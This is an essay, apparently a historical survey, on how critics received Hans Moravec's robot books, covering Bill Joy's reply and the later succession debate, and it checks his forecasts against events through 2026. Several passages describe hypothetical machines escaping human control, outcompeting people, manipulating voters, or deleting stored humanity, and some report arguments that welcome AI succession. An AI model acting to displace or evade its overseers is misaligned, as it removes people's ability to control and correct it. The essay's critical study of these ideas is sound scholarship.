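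The view also has moral consequences, which Moravec called "scary". If every possible mind exists anyway, someone who runs a simulation of people in agony hasn't created any suffering. He wrote that people who make such simulations and keep them sealed off "are not necessarily more wicked" than novelists with unhappy characters. He thought cruelty to people and robots in the ordinary world is worse than cruelty in fiction because it has consequences for the rest of us. One of these was that tortured minds might escape into data networks as "plagues of angry demons". Moravec rarely mentioned machine minds that harm people, and here he did so in an aside about metaphysics. Holt didn't take it up, and neither did McGinn in what Moravec and Tech Monitor report of him.

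### A universe already full of mind

Holt admitted that he wouldn't know how to prove that some objects have no minds. He asked instead why anyone should bother with robots if Moravec was right. Moravec looked forward to machines that would spread through space and turn the universe into mind, and Holt wondered what the point would be "if it already is mind".

Moravec's friends had noticed the same problem. After talking to him at a conference in February 1997, Max More told a mailing list that Moravec now saw no point in uploading or in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In Moravec's view, someone with a clever enough interpretation could find a mind in any wall or coffee cup, so nobody needed to go to such trouble to preserve one. More called this position "suicidal" and hoped to write a rebuttal once *Mind Age* came out. A 2001 post by Jesse Mazer to another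 list quotes Moravec as still maintaining that a rock is "a perfectly good implementation" of a universe and its inhabitants.

The 1998 essay could be used to answer Holt. Moravec describes a library that holds every possible book, arranged alphabetically. To find a masterpiece there, you have to choose its first letter, then its second, and so on to the end, which is as much work as writing it, so you learn nothing from the library as a whole. The minds hidden in rocks are like the books in this library, and building a robot is like writing one of the books down so that other people can read it.

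That gives people a reason to build robots, because they can talk to a robot and can't talk to a rock, but it doesn't give them a reason to think the universe will contain more mind afterwards. Moravec insisted that the rock minds "make complete sense to themselves" and are as real to themselves as we are to ourselves. In 1989 he had recommended the robots' expansion through space as "converting nonlife into mind". By 1998 he no longer believed there was any nonlife to convert, and the robots would add company for one another rather than more mind.

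## The general and science fiction press on Robot, 1998 and 1999

Booksellers and librarians were the first to hear about *Robot*, through short notices in three trade magazines they used to decide what to order. The notices appeared in the autumn of 1998. A buyer who read only one could have got quite the wrong idea of what Moravec expected to happen to people.

Publishers Weekly wrote on 5 October that robots would make the goods and grow the food, leaving people with "greater leisure and the sharing of wealth". The review does not mention human extinction. Its only hint of trouble is that "our robotic progeny may turn away from us in behavior and motive", which it presents as a twist from science fiction.

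Gilbert Taylor, writing in the American Library Association's magazine Booklist on 1 November, called Moravec "quite sanguine" about the coming of machine intelligence. He described the robots leaving to colonise space while the Earth remained as a nature refuge, but did not say whether anyone would live there.

Only the Kirkus Reviews reviewer, in an October notice, was plain about machines replacing humans. The reviewer promised the human race a long and graceful retirement "before the machines replace us entirely", and added that Moravec saw no problem with that. Ten years earlier, Kirkus had assured its readers that the robots in *Mind Children* wouldn't take over. The new reviewer recommended *Robot* especially to people "fearful of unchecked scientific progress". The reviewer defended Moravec's optimism in the rest of the notice, so the recommendation was probably meant to calm these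 people, though a book that predicts human replacement is an odd choice for that purpose.

### Retirement for everyone

Moravec's case for retirement begins with the idea that progress has worn people out. In his synopsis of the book, he argued that human instincts still suit life in a tribal village. Each later way of life has taken longer to learn, schooling can now take up half a working lifetime, and some people never adjust. If machines did the work, people could stop trying to keep up and return to something like village life.

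Charles Platt, who had profiled Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, passed this on to its readers in December 1998. In *Redundancy Has Its Virtues*, Platt (1998) wrote that "we'll celebrate our redundancy" because we inherited idleness from hunter-gatherers. He expected machines to take over housework, writing software and managing corporations within a few decades.

But having leisure is different from not being needed. A hunter who works three hours a day has plenty of leisure, but other people would go hungry without those three hours. Nobody would depend on Platt's retired people in this way. They could still need one another as parents and friends, which may be enough for many of them. The comparison with hunter-gatherers suggests that people can cope with free time, but it doesn't address Waldrop's worry about *Mind Children*, that people would lose their sense of purpose.

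Platt had once pressed Moravec on whether robot-run companies would cheat and steal, and Moravec had agreed that the arrangement was unstable. Platt left this out of the review. He did mention that "rogue intelligences" would take drastic measures by 2100 to increase their processing power, but only to explain how machines might come to run simulations of the 20th century. He also counted it in Moravec's favour that ideas some readers of *Mind Children* had found repugnant were beginning to seem commonplace, although familiarity doesn't make an idea more likely or less repugnant.

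An unsigned article, The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), gave a timetable for the loss of jobs. It said machines were already starting to move into accounting, product design and customer relations. They would take over research, engineering, marketing and executive decisions by around 2040, and humanity could retire as early as 2050. The writer noted that other experts expected human-level machines to take centuries, if they came at all. The writer also stated as fact that machines had replaced humans in most manufacturing jobs. Holt had counted only about a hundred thousand industrial robots, so this can be true only if "machines" includes non-robotic machinery, such as power looms, going back to the industrial revolution.

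The writer did see a bad side to retirement, because robots would outdo people so thoroughly that humans might end up as pets, or like animals in a nature preserve. People would own the robot companies "only nominally", while the companies repaired, reproduced and redesigned themselves at will. Someone who owns a company only in name can't order it to stop, but the writer didn't discuss this and moved on to what the robots might look like. The magazine was also selling the book, with a discount for members of the society behind the magazine.

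Gary Chapman also used the image of pets in his Los Angeles Times column of 15 March on the Indiana symposium. He wrote that future computers might keep people only for amusement, or "by virtue of the machines' benevolence". He didn't mention unemployment or discuss what would happen if the benevolence ended, since he was more interested in whether anyone would build such machines.

He had some reason for doubt. In the 1980s the Defense Department had paid lavishly for research on "smart" weapons and "battle management systems", and investors had backed the companies that grew out of it. Nearly all of those companies had since gone out of business. A joke of the time went, "If it works, it's not AI." Critics took it to mean that the field never produced anything that worked. The field's supporters meant that other kinds of programming quickly absorbed whatever did work, in which case the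 field's record looked worse than it was.

Chapman complained that none of the three books at the symposium dealt with Searle's argument that computers follow instructions without grasping meaning. This is a little unfair to *Robot*, because according to Easton, one of the nine objections Moravec tried to answer was that machines have no inner experience to give their thoughts meaning. What seems to be the same column by Chapman also appeared on a news site on 21 March, titled *When humans are obsolete* and credited to Greg Miller.

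### Dewdney on rules for robots

Christopher Dewdney, who had written his own book about the transhuman era, liked *Robot* almost without reserve. In *We, robots?*, a review in Toronto's Globe and Mail on 27 February, Dewdney (1999) admired Moravec for continuing to believe in robots in a decade when talk of them brought "snickers and blank stares" and unsold lawn-mowing robots sat in warehouses all over North America.

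He was also the only one of these reviewers to explain why Moravec expected capitalism to end within a century. A robot company that pays its owners has less to spend on improving itself than a rival that doesn't. Suppose two companies start out equal, and each earns 10 per cent a year on what it has. One reinvests everything, and the other gives half to its owners and so grows at 5 per cent. After fifty years the first is about ten times the size of the second. In the long run, only companies without owners to support survive.

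With no wages or dividends, people would depend on the pensions that Moravec wanted to fund by taxing the robot companies. But a tax takes money out of a company just as a dividend does, so only a strong government could keep it in place.

Dewdney noticed how much government Moravec now wanted. He wrote that "Moravec the libertarian" seemed at times to have given way to "Moravec the authoritarian", but then decided that his worries were "premature". He explained that all the rules were ways of getting superintelligences off the Earth and into space, where they could compete, evolve and absorb one another freely. A human who chose to become an Ex would also have to leave Earth.

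Dewdney feared that Moravec would control the machines too tightly, and was relieved to find that they would escape most of the control. He did not ask who could make a superintelligence leave Earth or what would prevent it from coming back, questions that might occur to a reader who cared more about the people left there. He also took it for granted that the machines would be conscious, which McGinn had disputed in *The New York Times* eight weeks earlier, and called doubt on this point a "misperception".

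### Two views from science fiction

Tom Easton, the book columnist of the science fiction magazine *Analog*, thought neither Moravec nor his opponents could prove their case. In his April 1999 review, he wrote that both displayed "an almost religious adherence to their beliefs", with Moravec putting his faith in his dreams and his opponents in tradition. Easton thought robotics was still too young for anyone to predict with confidence the leaps Moravec described, but he considered it just as unreasonable to say they couldn't happen. He was "inclined to side with Moravec".

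This is fair to people who declare intelligent machines impossible. But many critics had said only that Moravec didn't know when the machines would come, and Easton's remark about the state of the field supports their point. "Tradition" is also a poor word for the position of Penrose, the one opponent Easton named. Penrose had proposed and argued for a new kind of physics that most physicists saw no need for.

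Easton first drafted the review for the cancelled *Mind Age*. In the draft he circulated in 1997, people eat the lotus "in idle bliss" while a few adventurous ones leave for space. The printed version is darker. The robots who support the idle humans are "happy slaves", and natural selection guarantees that some of their descendants will be predators. These would absorb the materials, energy and even the programs of anything that couldn't resist or escape. Their prey would include Exes, so anyone who gave up human form "would have to move fast" on leaving Earth.

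Both additions deserved more attention than Easton gave them. If the robots are conscious, as Moravec believed, it matters whether building a contented slave is wrong. Moravec had also offered downloading as a kind of immortality, but the people most likely to accept it, those too restless for retirement, would apparently spend it fleeing the predators. Easton treated the predators as part of a lively "ecosystem" in space and called the book a treat for the mind. He reported Moravec's forecast without objecting to it.

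Easton had also written that Moravec's ideas enchant science fiction readers and terrify other people, but six months later they upset a reviewer in another science fiction magazine. Robert Killheffer (1999) reviewed *Robot* in his column, *Books*, in the October/November issue of *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, along with Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and a collection of essays by the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. He had championed artificial intelligence for as long as he could remember and had cheered for Deep Blue against Kasparov, and his reaction to Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts surprised him. He compared the feeling to working out how many more books he would live to read, which came to four or five thousand.

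Killheffer didn't doubt that the robots were technically possible. He found Moravec easier to believe than Kurzweil, because Moravec had spent his career on machine vision and navigation and knew how hard they were. Moravec put human-level machines at 2050, about twenty years later than Kurzweil did, because he thought they would also need to move about and handle things as people do. Killheffer suspected some "tunnel vision" in this view, since Moravec was a roboticist, but he agreed that intelligent machines would have to be useful before they could be more than a laboratory curiosity.

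What came next troubled Killheffer. Moravec expected the machines to let people live out their lives on a peaceful and depopulated Earth. If the machines' interests ever became "incompatible with old earth's continued existence", they would preserve people "in some form". Rationally, Killheffer agreed with the arguments in principle, but he felt "a powerful resistance". People would not build moon colonies or Mars bases, or spread out into the galaxy. He wasn't sure whether he was merely nostalgic for a future that could never happen, but he leaned towards thinking that "No species should accept extinction without a fight."

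In that sentence Killheffer states his view without giving a reason, but his examples suggest a better argument. He wanted people to travel to the stars, even though he would be dead long before they arrived, and the prospect of machines going instead meant little to him. Moravec would say that the machines are our children, and that parents who can't make a journey are often glad when their children can. Killheffer could answer that those parents expect their children to be human. Both men cared about what would happen long after their deaths, but they disagreed about which travellers would count as their own people, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

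Killheffer was puzzled that Clarke, whom he considered a more humane writer, had once taken Moravec's side. In a 1962 essay Clarke predicted that "the machine is going to take over" and asked why anyone should expect the species to be immortal when no individual is. But when one person dies, other people can remember them and finish what they started, while after the last person dies perhaps only the robots could do that. By 1972 Clarke had settled on coexistence, with people living in a kind of Eden while the machines' culture went its own "unfathomable way".

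Killheffer thought both Moravec and Kurzweil were vulnerable to the question "Why would we ever choose a future like this?" People might decide not to build the robots, he wrote, or might make sure the robots didn't get "any funny ideas about shoving us out of the driver's seat". He had already objected that Kurzweil relied too heavily on inevitability. Curiosity might guarantee that somebody would try uploading, but plenty of people would refuse, and uploaded communities might remain marginal.

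This works well for uploading, since each person can say no. It is less convincing for robots that improve themselves, because one company or country could build them and everyone else would have to live with the result. Moravec had told Bertocchini that competition made stopping practically impossible. Killheffer didn't answer this, or explain how people might keep the robots in their place. He mostly argued that succession was undesirable, and assumed that people might well manage to control the robots.

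### Jobs, purpose, harm and control

The reviewers differed in which troubles they mentioned and in whether they minded them. In the table, "reported" means that a reviewer repeated a trouble as part of the forecast, or as a possibility, without arguing about it. "Harm" means machines injuring or destroying people, but not a gentle extinction. The last row covers Christine Walker's review in New York Press, Walker (1999), *Emptying the Trash*.

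| Reviewer | Jobs | Loss of purpose or standing | Harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | Reported | No | No | Reported |
| Kirkus Reviews | Reported | No | No | No |
| Booklist | No | No | No | Reported |
| Platt | Reported | Dismissed | No | Reported |
| The Futurist | Reported | Reported | No | Reported |
| Dewdney | Reported | No | No | Reported |
| Los Angeles Times | No | Reported | Hinted at, by Kuipers | Reported |
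| Easton | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Killheffer | No | Objected | No | Objected |
| Walker | Reported | No | Objected | Objected |

Seven of the ten reviewers mentioned the end of work. None of the seven treated it as a hardship, because the pensions Moravec described reassured them. Case did treat it as a hardship in 2000, when he warned of people whom nobody would employ at any wage.

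*Book Reviews of Robot* also lists reviews in *The Washington Post* (8 November 1998), the *Houston Chronicle* (17 January 1999), the webzine *Event Horizon* (24 April 1999) and the magazine *Red Herring* (June 1999), but it gives only their dates, not the reviewers' criticisms. Eliot Cohen reviewed the book for *Foreign Affairs*, but a catalogue entry for his review gives the publisher's description instead of his opinion.

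### The "empty the trash" argument

"I will live human and die human," Walker began, in the issue of 17 February 1999. Her tone was mocking, but she conceded a good deal. She did not dispute Moravec's view of consciousness, remarking that "atoms are atoms are atoms". She reported without objection that home computers would match the brain before 2030. She also thought his short-term predictions in *Mind Children* had held up pretty well, citing personal computers that could now recognise print and speech, and a small German robot vacuum cleaner that had been on the evening news a few weeks before.

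She disagreed with him about what the robots would do with us. Moravec had suggested that expanding machine minds might one day swallow the Earth and everyone on it, but keep them all going as a simulation. People would carry on without noticing any change. They would be "valued houseguests of transcendent patrons", and more secure in their existence than ever before. Walker's reply goes roughly like this:

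1. Robots will come to design themselves, and after some generations will be minds that people can't begin to understand.
2. Minds like that will have no use for the specks of information in human heads.
3. They won't keep it out of gratitude either. Walker may be a distant "mind-child" of the amoeba, but she felt that she owed it nothing, and she had consulted neither amoeba nor chimpanzee in writing her article.
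4. Even a home computer can "empty the trash" at the click of a key, and the minds that inherit the universe will be far more efficient.
5. So they will throw us away.

Moravec's best reply would be about cost. Walker quoted his figure for storing everyone alive, 10²⁸ bits. It agrees with what he told the librarians in 1992, when he allowed up to 10¹⁵ bits for a mind and perhaps a thousand times as much for a simulated body and its surroundings. For the six billion people of 1999 that comes to:

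6 × 10⁹ people × 10¹⁸ bits = 6 × 10²⁷ bits, or roughly 10²⁸.

She also quoted his estimate that this future cyberspace could easily hold a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. At 10¹⁵ bits for a human mind, that makes:

10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵ bits.

Humanity would therefore fill about one part in 10¹⁷ of the space, like one byte in a hundred million gigabytes, so erasing it would free too little space to be worthwhile.

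This weakens the fourth step, because efficiency would give the machines hardly any reason to delete us. But Walker doesn't really need that step. People also lose files they could easily have kept, because they move to a new computer and don't think the old files worth copying. If the machines are as indifferent as the second and third steps suggest, humanity could disappear in the same way, without anyone deciding to destroy it. The houseguests would also need computing power as well as storage, because they have to be running to live as Moravec describes, and their hosts might prefer to use that power for something else.

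The amoeba comparison is weaker. Walker had no interest in amoebas, but some biologists spend their careers on them. Among a quadrillion superminds there might be a few antiquarians, and a few would be enough because the work would take so little of their resources. Their interest might not protect people for long, since a biologist may discard the amoebas when an experiment ends. But it helps Moravec's case that engineers will design the first robots and can try to make them care about people, whereas amoebas had no part in designing Walker.

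Walker partly allowed for this. She hoped that people would program computers to serve and protect their creators, "at least for a time", but saw danger in later generations that would redesign themselves. Moravec could hardly disagree, since he expected the "tame" machines to protect people only for a while before the "wild" ones inherited the future. People's safety would then depend on whether the wild machines continued to value them, and he offered no mechanism to ensure that they would.

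Moravec's view of survival makes the danger worse. If a person is a pattern, as he believed, then deleting every copy kills the person. Killing six billion people with bodies would take a great deal of violence, but a single command could delete them all if they were stored as data. Backup copies protect against accidents, but not against a host who controls all the copies.

This is a danger objection because Walker disputed Moravec's account of what would happen. He forecast that people would be safe inside the machines' minds, and she argued that the machines would get rid of them. A reader could share all his values, and even look forward to being a houseguest, but still have reason to worry. Penrose had been alarmed by mutating computer viruses in 1990 but hadn't described what they might do to anyone. Walker identified the victims and explained why the machines wouldn't need to hate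 people or want anything from them to get rid of them.

She gave no estimate of how likely this was, and she thought nothing could improve our chances of survival unless we changed human nature. Her evidence was Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer, Richard Feynman and their colleagues built the first atomic bomb. She wrote that they had known for some time that the work might benefit people or destroy them, and they carried on. Creating something, in her view, "conquers doubt" and makes scientists and engineers feel like gods, and she concluded that "we can't stop."

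The example shows that one group of gifted people didn't stop, but it doesn't show that nobody could. The physicists also depended on a government that wanted the bomb and paid for it. Even if roboticists can't restrain themselves, their funders might. A few weeks later in the Los Angeles Times, Benjamin Kuipers drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, remarking that knowing how to split atoms doesn't oblige anyone to build a nuclear arsenal. But by 1999 several governments had built one, so the history supports Walker's pessimism more than Kuipers's distinction.

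## Readings since 2000, and how the forecasts have fared

The most influential hostile reader of *Robot* was probably Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Sixteen months after the book came out, *Wired* ran his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" as its April 2000 cover story. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might drive humanity extinct, and that scientists should stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge.

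Joy read *Robot* around the same time as Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions would be better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy was appalled by the crimes but couldn't dismiss the argument, and he found *Robot* "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski.

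### The marsupials of South America

In the passage Joy quoted at greatest length, Moravec compared robots to the placental mammals that invaded South America. He wrote that the continent was full of marsupials until land rose to join it to North America. Placental mammals then came south and, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot companies would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

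This can happen without any robot meaning harm. Suppose a family can pay $1,000 a year for the field that grows its food, and a robot company can earn $10,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels. The company will outbid the family, and if the same thing happens to every field, the family starves.

Moravec immediately described a way to avoid this outcome, which Joy also quoted. Moravec wrote that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robot companies and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Joy therefore didn't distort the passage, but he drew a different lesson from it. Moravec was arguing for pensions, while Joy saw "a textbook dystopia" in which only tax law protected people from extinction.

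In 1993, Moravec had described how people might keep control of the robot companies. They would write all of corporate law into the companies' software, so that the companies would have no desire to cheat. Competition law would break up any company that grew too large. He admitted that accident or malice might still produce "a rogue robot or corporation", which the others would have to suppress.

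The same article contains a good reason to doubt that this would work. Moravec expected companies competing for customers to build ever more accurate models of human psychology, and to steer people with subtle cues "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those people are also the voters who must keep the taxes and laws in place, and the companies could presumably use the same methods to persuade them to support a tax cut. Joy missed this difficulty because he mentioned the laws only to mock the idea of decreeing that robots be nice.

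The biology behind the comparison is weaker than either man assumed. *Bill Joy's Fears*, a reply on a personal website, goes too far in calling the claim that species almost never survive superior competitors "utterly wrong". But opossums, which are marsupials, survived the meeting of the continents and spread north as far as Canada, and several of South America's large pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived in numbers. The comparison also leaves out an advantage people have over the marsupials, since people design the robots and could tax them.

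### What Joy added

Joy accepted more of the forecast than most of Moravec's critics had. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought intelligent robots might follow. But Moravec's case for welcoming these robots depended on their being our children, and Joy wrote that they "would in no sense be our children". He also doubted that people who downloaded themselves would still be themselves, or even human, though he offered no argument against pattern identity.

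Joy's other additions came from outside *Robot*. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Joy thought that small groups, or even one person, might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. *Our Technological Future* (Dixon 2000) explained that Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would greatly amplify it, since a plague or a self-copying machine spreads, whereas a bomb goes off once. In an interview with Casey Walker, Joy said that disaster could follow from good or bad intentions and might begin as an accident.

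In his essay, Joy therefore raises the objection about danger on a much larger scale than Penrose did in his paragraph on computer viruses or Christine Walker did in her argument about emptying the trash. Unlike them, he also proposed a remedy, which he called relinquishment. It was an agreement to limit research, backed by inspections like those for biological weapons and by a code of conduct for scientists.

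### The first replies

The danger from robots got less attention than the rest of Joy's essay. The Register (2000) reported on 17 March that Joy was "particularly exercised" by the possibility of robots escaping human control, but that sensationalists had seized on the quotation from Kaczynski.

Moravec answered Joy in person at Stanford on 1 April, at a symposium the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised. An eyewitness account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* (2000), puts the audience at 700 to 800. Joy worried that machines with enormous processing power would have no values to govern what they did. Kurzweil made the audience laugh with a fake press release in which Joy gave up developing software and hardware. Kurzweil later conceded that completely unrestrained development was probably naive.

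Moravec's reply appears in organism.earth's transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He said people's apprehension came largely from fear of change. Knowledge of how to make dynamite also spreads from person to person, he said, and society had evolved ways of coping with bombers, just as animals evolved immune systems once other organisms began to eat them. If someone made a new disease, he said, perhaps a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had made it. He put the possibility of halting these technologies at "essentially zero" because of competition, the same reason he had given Bertocchini.

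The comparison with immune systems is not very reassuring, because immune systems evolved through many organisms dying and a few surviving to breed. A species also has to survive the first attack to adapt to the second. Moravec granted that there "may be considerable damage" first. He added that nanotechnology could cancel out biotechnology and that "robotics can evade both", since people could escape a plague by ceasing to be biological. Someone who, like Joy, feared the loss of humanity would probably not have been reassured by this.

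In his answer to Joy, Moravec discussed terrorists and diseases, then robot vacuum cleaners. He did not return to his own passage about marsupials, which Joy had made central to the case against robots.

Other critics also set the robots aside. In Reason's *Joy, to the World*, Virginia Postrel traced the marsupial argument to Moravec and agreed that self-replicating technologies "can be genuinely scary". But when she explained why nobody could enforce a ban, she wrote "let's leave aside the killer robots" and discussed biology and nanotechnology. She argued that inspectors would have to watch every garage and basement on a planet of six billion people, and that the promise of wealth and cures would tempt many people to cheat. In IT World Canada's *I believe Bill Joy is wrong*, a journalist similarly accepted the danger from new weapons but doubted that machines would supplant people.

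Max More took the robots more seriously. In his reply to Joy, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he suggested that Joy had cited only Moravec on superintelligent machines because Moravec's view was "the most frightening available". More wrote that, at worst, the machines might remove people as an annoyance. He called Moravec's future an "apartheid of human and machine" and preferred Kurzweil's, in which people gradually merge with their technology. He also granted that somebody needed to think harder about how to limit runaway artificial intelligence.

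More was one of Moravec's warmest admirers, and his concession suggests that even enthusiasts could see the danger once a hostile reader pointed it out. His solution is less convincing. Merging would avoid a conflict only if separate machines didn't outpace the people who were merging, and Moravec's argument from competition gives some reason to expect that they would.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000), of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought it was too early to worry about robots. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that people in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had greatly slowed that technology, and they expected society to restrain robots too. They also thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine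 with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old.

Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that faster chips do not make smarter machines, according to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that Raj Reddy, who had founded the Robotics Institute where Moravec worked, said none of the predictions by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he didn't expect society to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities.

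### Second thoughts in the 2000s

Some sceptics who returned to *Mind Children* in the following years had enjoyed it. *MindChildren*, a web page from April 2003, still recommended the book. Its writer, who had exchanged emails with Moravec as a graduate student in the 1970s, noted that more than a third of the time between the book's publication and 2030 had passed and asked, "where's the fundamental software progress?" He thought even a curve that starts slowly should have produced something noticeable by then. He called himself a short-term sceptic and a long-term believer in strong AI.

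Moravec made a more embarrassing forecast on page 23 of his book, where he predicted a general-purpose robot for the home within ten years. When the book was nearly twenty years old, a reader wrote in a review, reproduced in a catalogue entry for the book, that computers now had the power Moravec had been hoping for, but there was still no such robot.

This is right about the home robot, though not about human equivalence. In 1993 Moravec estimated that his first generation of robots would need only about 1,000 MIPS, and in 2000 he put the figure at 5,000. An ordinary desktop computer had passed both figures by the time of the review. The absence of the robot was therefore good evidence for the old objection that having the hardware doesn't mean having the software.

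In 2004 Moravec recalled that his earliest written estimate, from 1974, had been a trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He had expected his crash programme to cost a few billion dollars, but by the end of the 1970s he realised nobody would pay for it. He attributed the changes in his predicted dates to what computers cost and who would buy them, and didn't mention the ten-year forecast for the home.

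### Moravec in arguments about succession

Roboticists continued to cite Joy and Moravec as opposite extremes. In Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom, Robots of the Future Raise Ethical Concerns*, a robotics researcher contrasted Joy's wish to end research with Moravec's forecast, made "somewhat gleefully", that robots would be our natural successors.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the phrase "mind children" reached people who had never heard of the books. The *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd wrote that our mind children were still toddlers, that a rebellious adolescence was coming, and that once they grew up we would be the family pets. Moravec had compared people to proud parents, and Dowd added the difficulties of parenthood to the comparison. Her column led Tony, a blogger at the City University of New York, to *Mind Children*, which he found "very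 techno-centric". He also reprinted Waldrop's 1989 review, including its complaint that people would simply fade away.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on training computer programs with rewards, drew on *Robot* in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. He quoted Moravec's lines about machines displacing us from existence and about bowing out when we can no longer contribute. Unlike Joy, he argued that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, opposes this view and cites Moravec as an early advocate of what Torres calls pro-extinctionism.

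Sutton and Joy both took Moravec's forecast seriously but disagreed about whether to welcome it. Sutton's case rests heavily on the claim that succession will happen anyway. That could justify preparing for succession, but it is a poor reason to approve of it, since people make wills without thinking death is good. To show that succession would be good, he still needs Moravec's claim that the machines are our descendants in a sense that ought to matter to us, which Joy and Torres reject.

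### The forecasts beside the record

Moravec gave dates, so readers can check many of his forecasts. The prices in the table are for the computer or graphics card alone.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose home robot within ten years | 1988 | Nobody had one by 1998 |
| Brain-scale power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | 1988 | Virginia Tech did it in 2004 for about $6 million |
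| 10 trillion operations a second for $10,000 by 2020 to 2030 | 1988 | A $700 graphics card did it in 2017 |
| 100 trillion operations a second for $1,000 by about 2030 | 1998 | A $2,000 graphics card did it in 2025 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner that maps the house before 2010 | 2000 | Neato sold one from 2010 |
| Human equivalence by about 2028 | 1988 | Not yet due |
| Human equivalence by 2040 | 1998 | Not yet due |

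Moravec's hardware forecasts did very well. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, did about 11 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second for less than a tenth of the price he had allowed. The RTX 5090, from 2025, does about 105 trillion and would meet the harder target from *Robot* if its price halved.

The hardware still has far less memory, though, than the brain has by Moravec's own rule, which is 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that. It is a graphics card, and Moravec had noted that video processors have far more speed than memory. Working memory of 100 terabytes would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so brain-scale hardware is not yet cheap if the memory figure matters.

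The larger surprise was how much computing it takes to produce the program. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. On a machine with the power Moravec gave the brain, that would take:

2 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations a second = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 6,000 years.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, foresaw that factories would train programs on big computers, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of a robot's own, and then copy the results into every machine. Companies now build artificial intelligence in roughly this way, but they train it with far more than 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer.

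Both sides of the argument about hardware and software were partly right. Dertouzos was right that faster chips don't become clever by themselves, and researchers needed new methods. But those methods use enormous amounts of computing to learn, so Moravec was right that the field had had too little computing power. Better programs have since cut costs faster than better chips alone could. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about thirteenfold a year, whereas on Moravec's hardware curve the computing a dollar buys only doubled each year.

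Reddy's economic objection has fared worst. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computers for artificial intelligence, and they openly aim to build systems that exceed human abilities. Most of this money has gone into data centres rather than robots, so he was closer to the truth about robots.

### Theorems before housework

At Stanford in 2000, Moravec described a robot vacuum cleaner that would explore a house when it came out of its box, build a map, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. iRobot's first Roomba, in 2002, mostly bumped its way around. Mapping cleaners arrived about when he expected, and a Roomba that emptied itself into its dock went on sale in 2018. But he also thought such machines might lead to a first general-purpose robot, able to run a program for any simple chore, as soon as 2010. His original date for such a robot had been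 1998. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

Machines have meanwhile gone much further in reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, which is roughly a century of work for a single agent. Mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit, but a computer has checked the proof. OpenAI's proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. In November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, relying heavily on AI, proved that the equations can break down without one, as Terence Tao described in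 "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026).

In 1993 Moravec wrote that reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting", because evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting our sight and movement and very little time on our logic. He predicted that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in forty years. In mathematics, they reached that level in thirty-three years, by 2026.

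Moravec was wrong about how machines would acquire human abilities. He expected their intelligence to progress from a lizard's level to a mouse's and then a monkey's, and thought that work on robots would bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems. In his account, a robot would understand "the water is running in the bathtub" by updating its simulation of the house and predicting that the bath would overflow. Instead, companies trained neural networks on vast amounts of text, and these learned to talk, write programs and prove theorems without a robot body. A critic who held only that human abilities wouldn't arrive by Moravec's route has so far been largely right.

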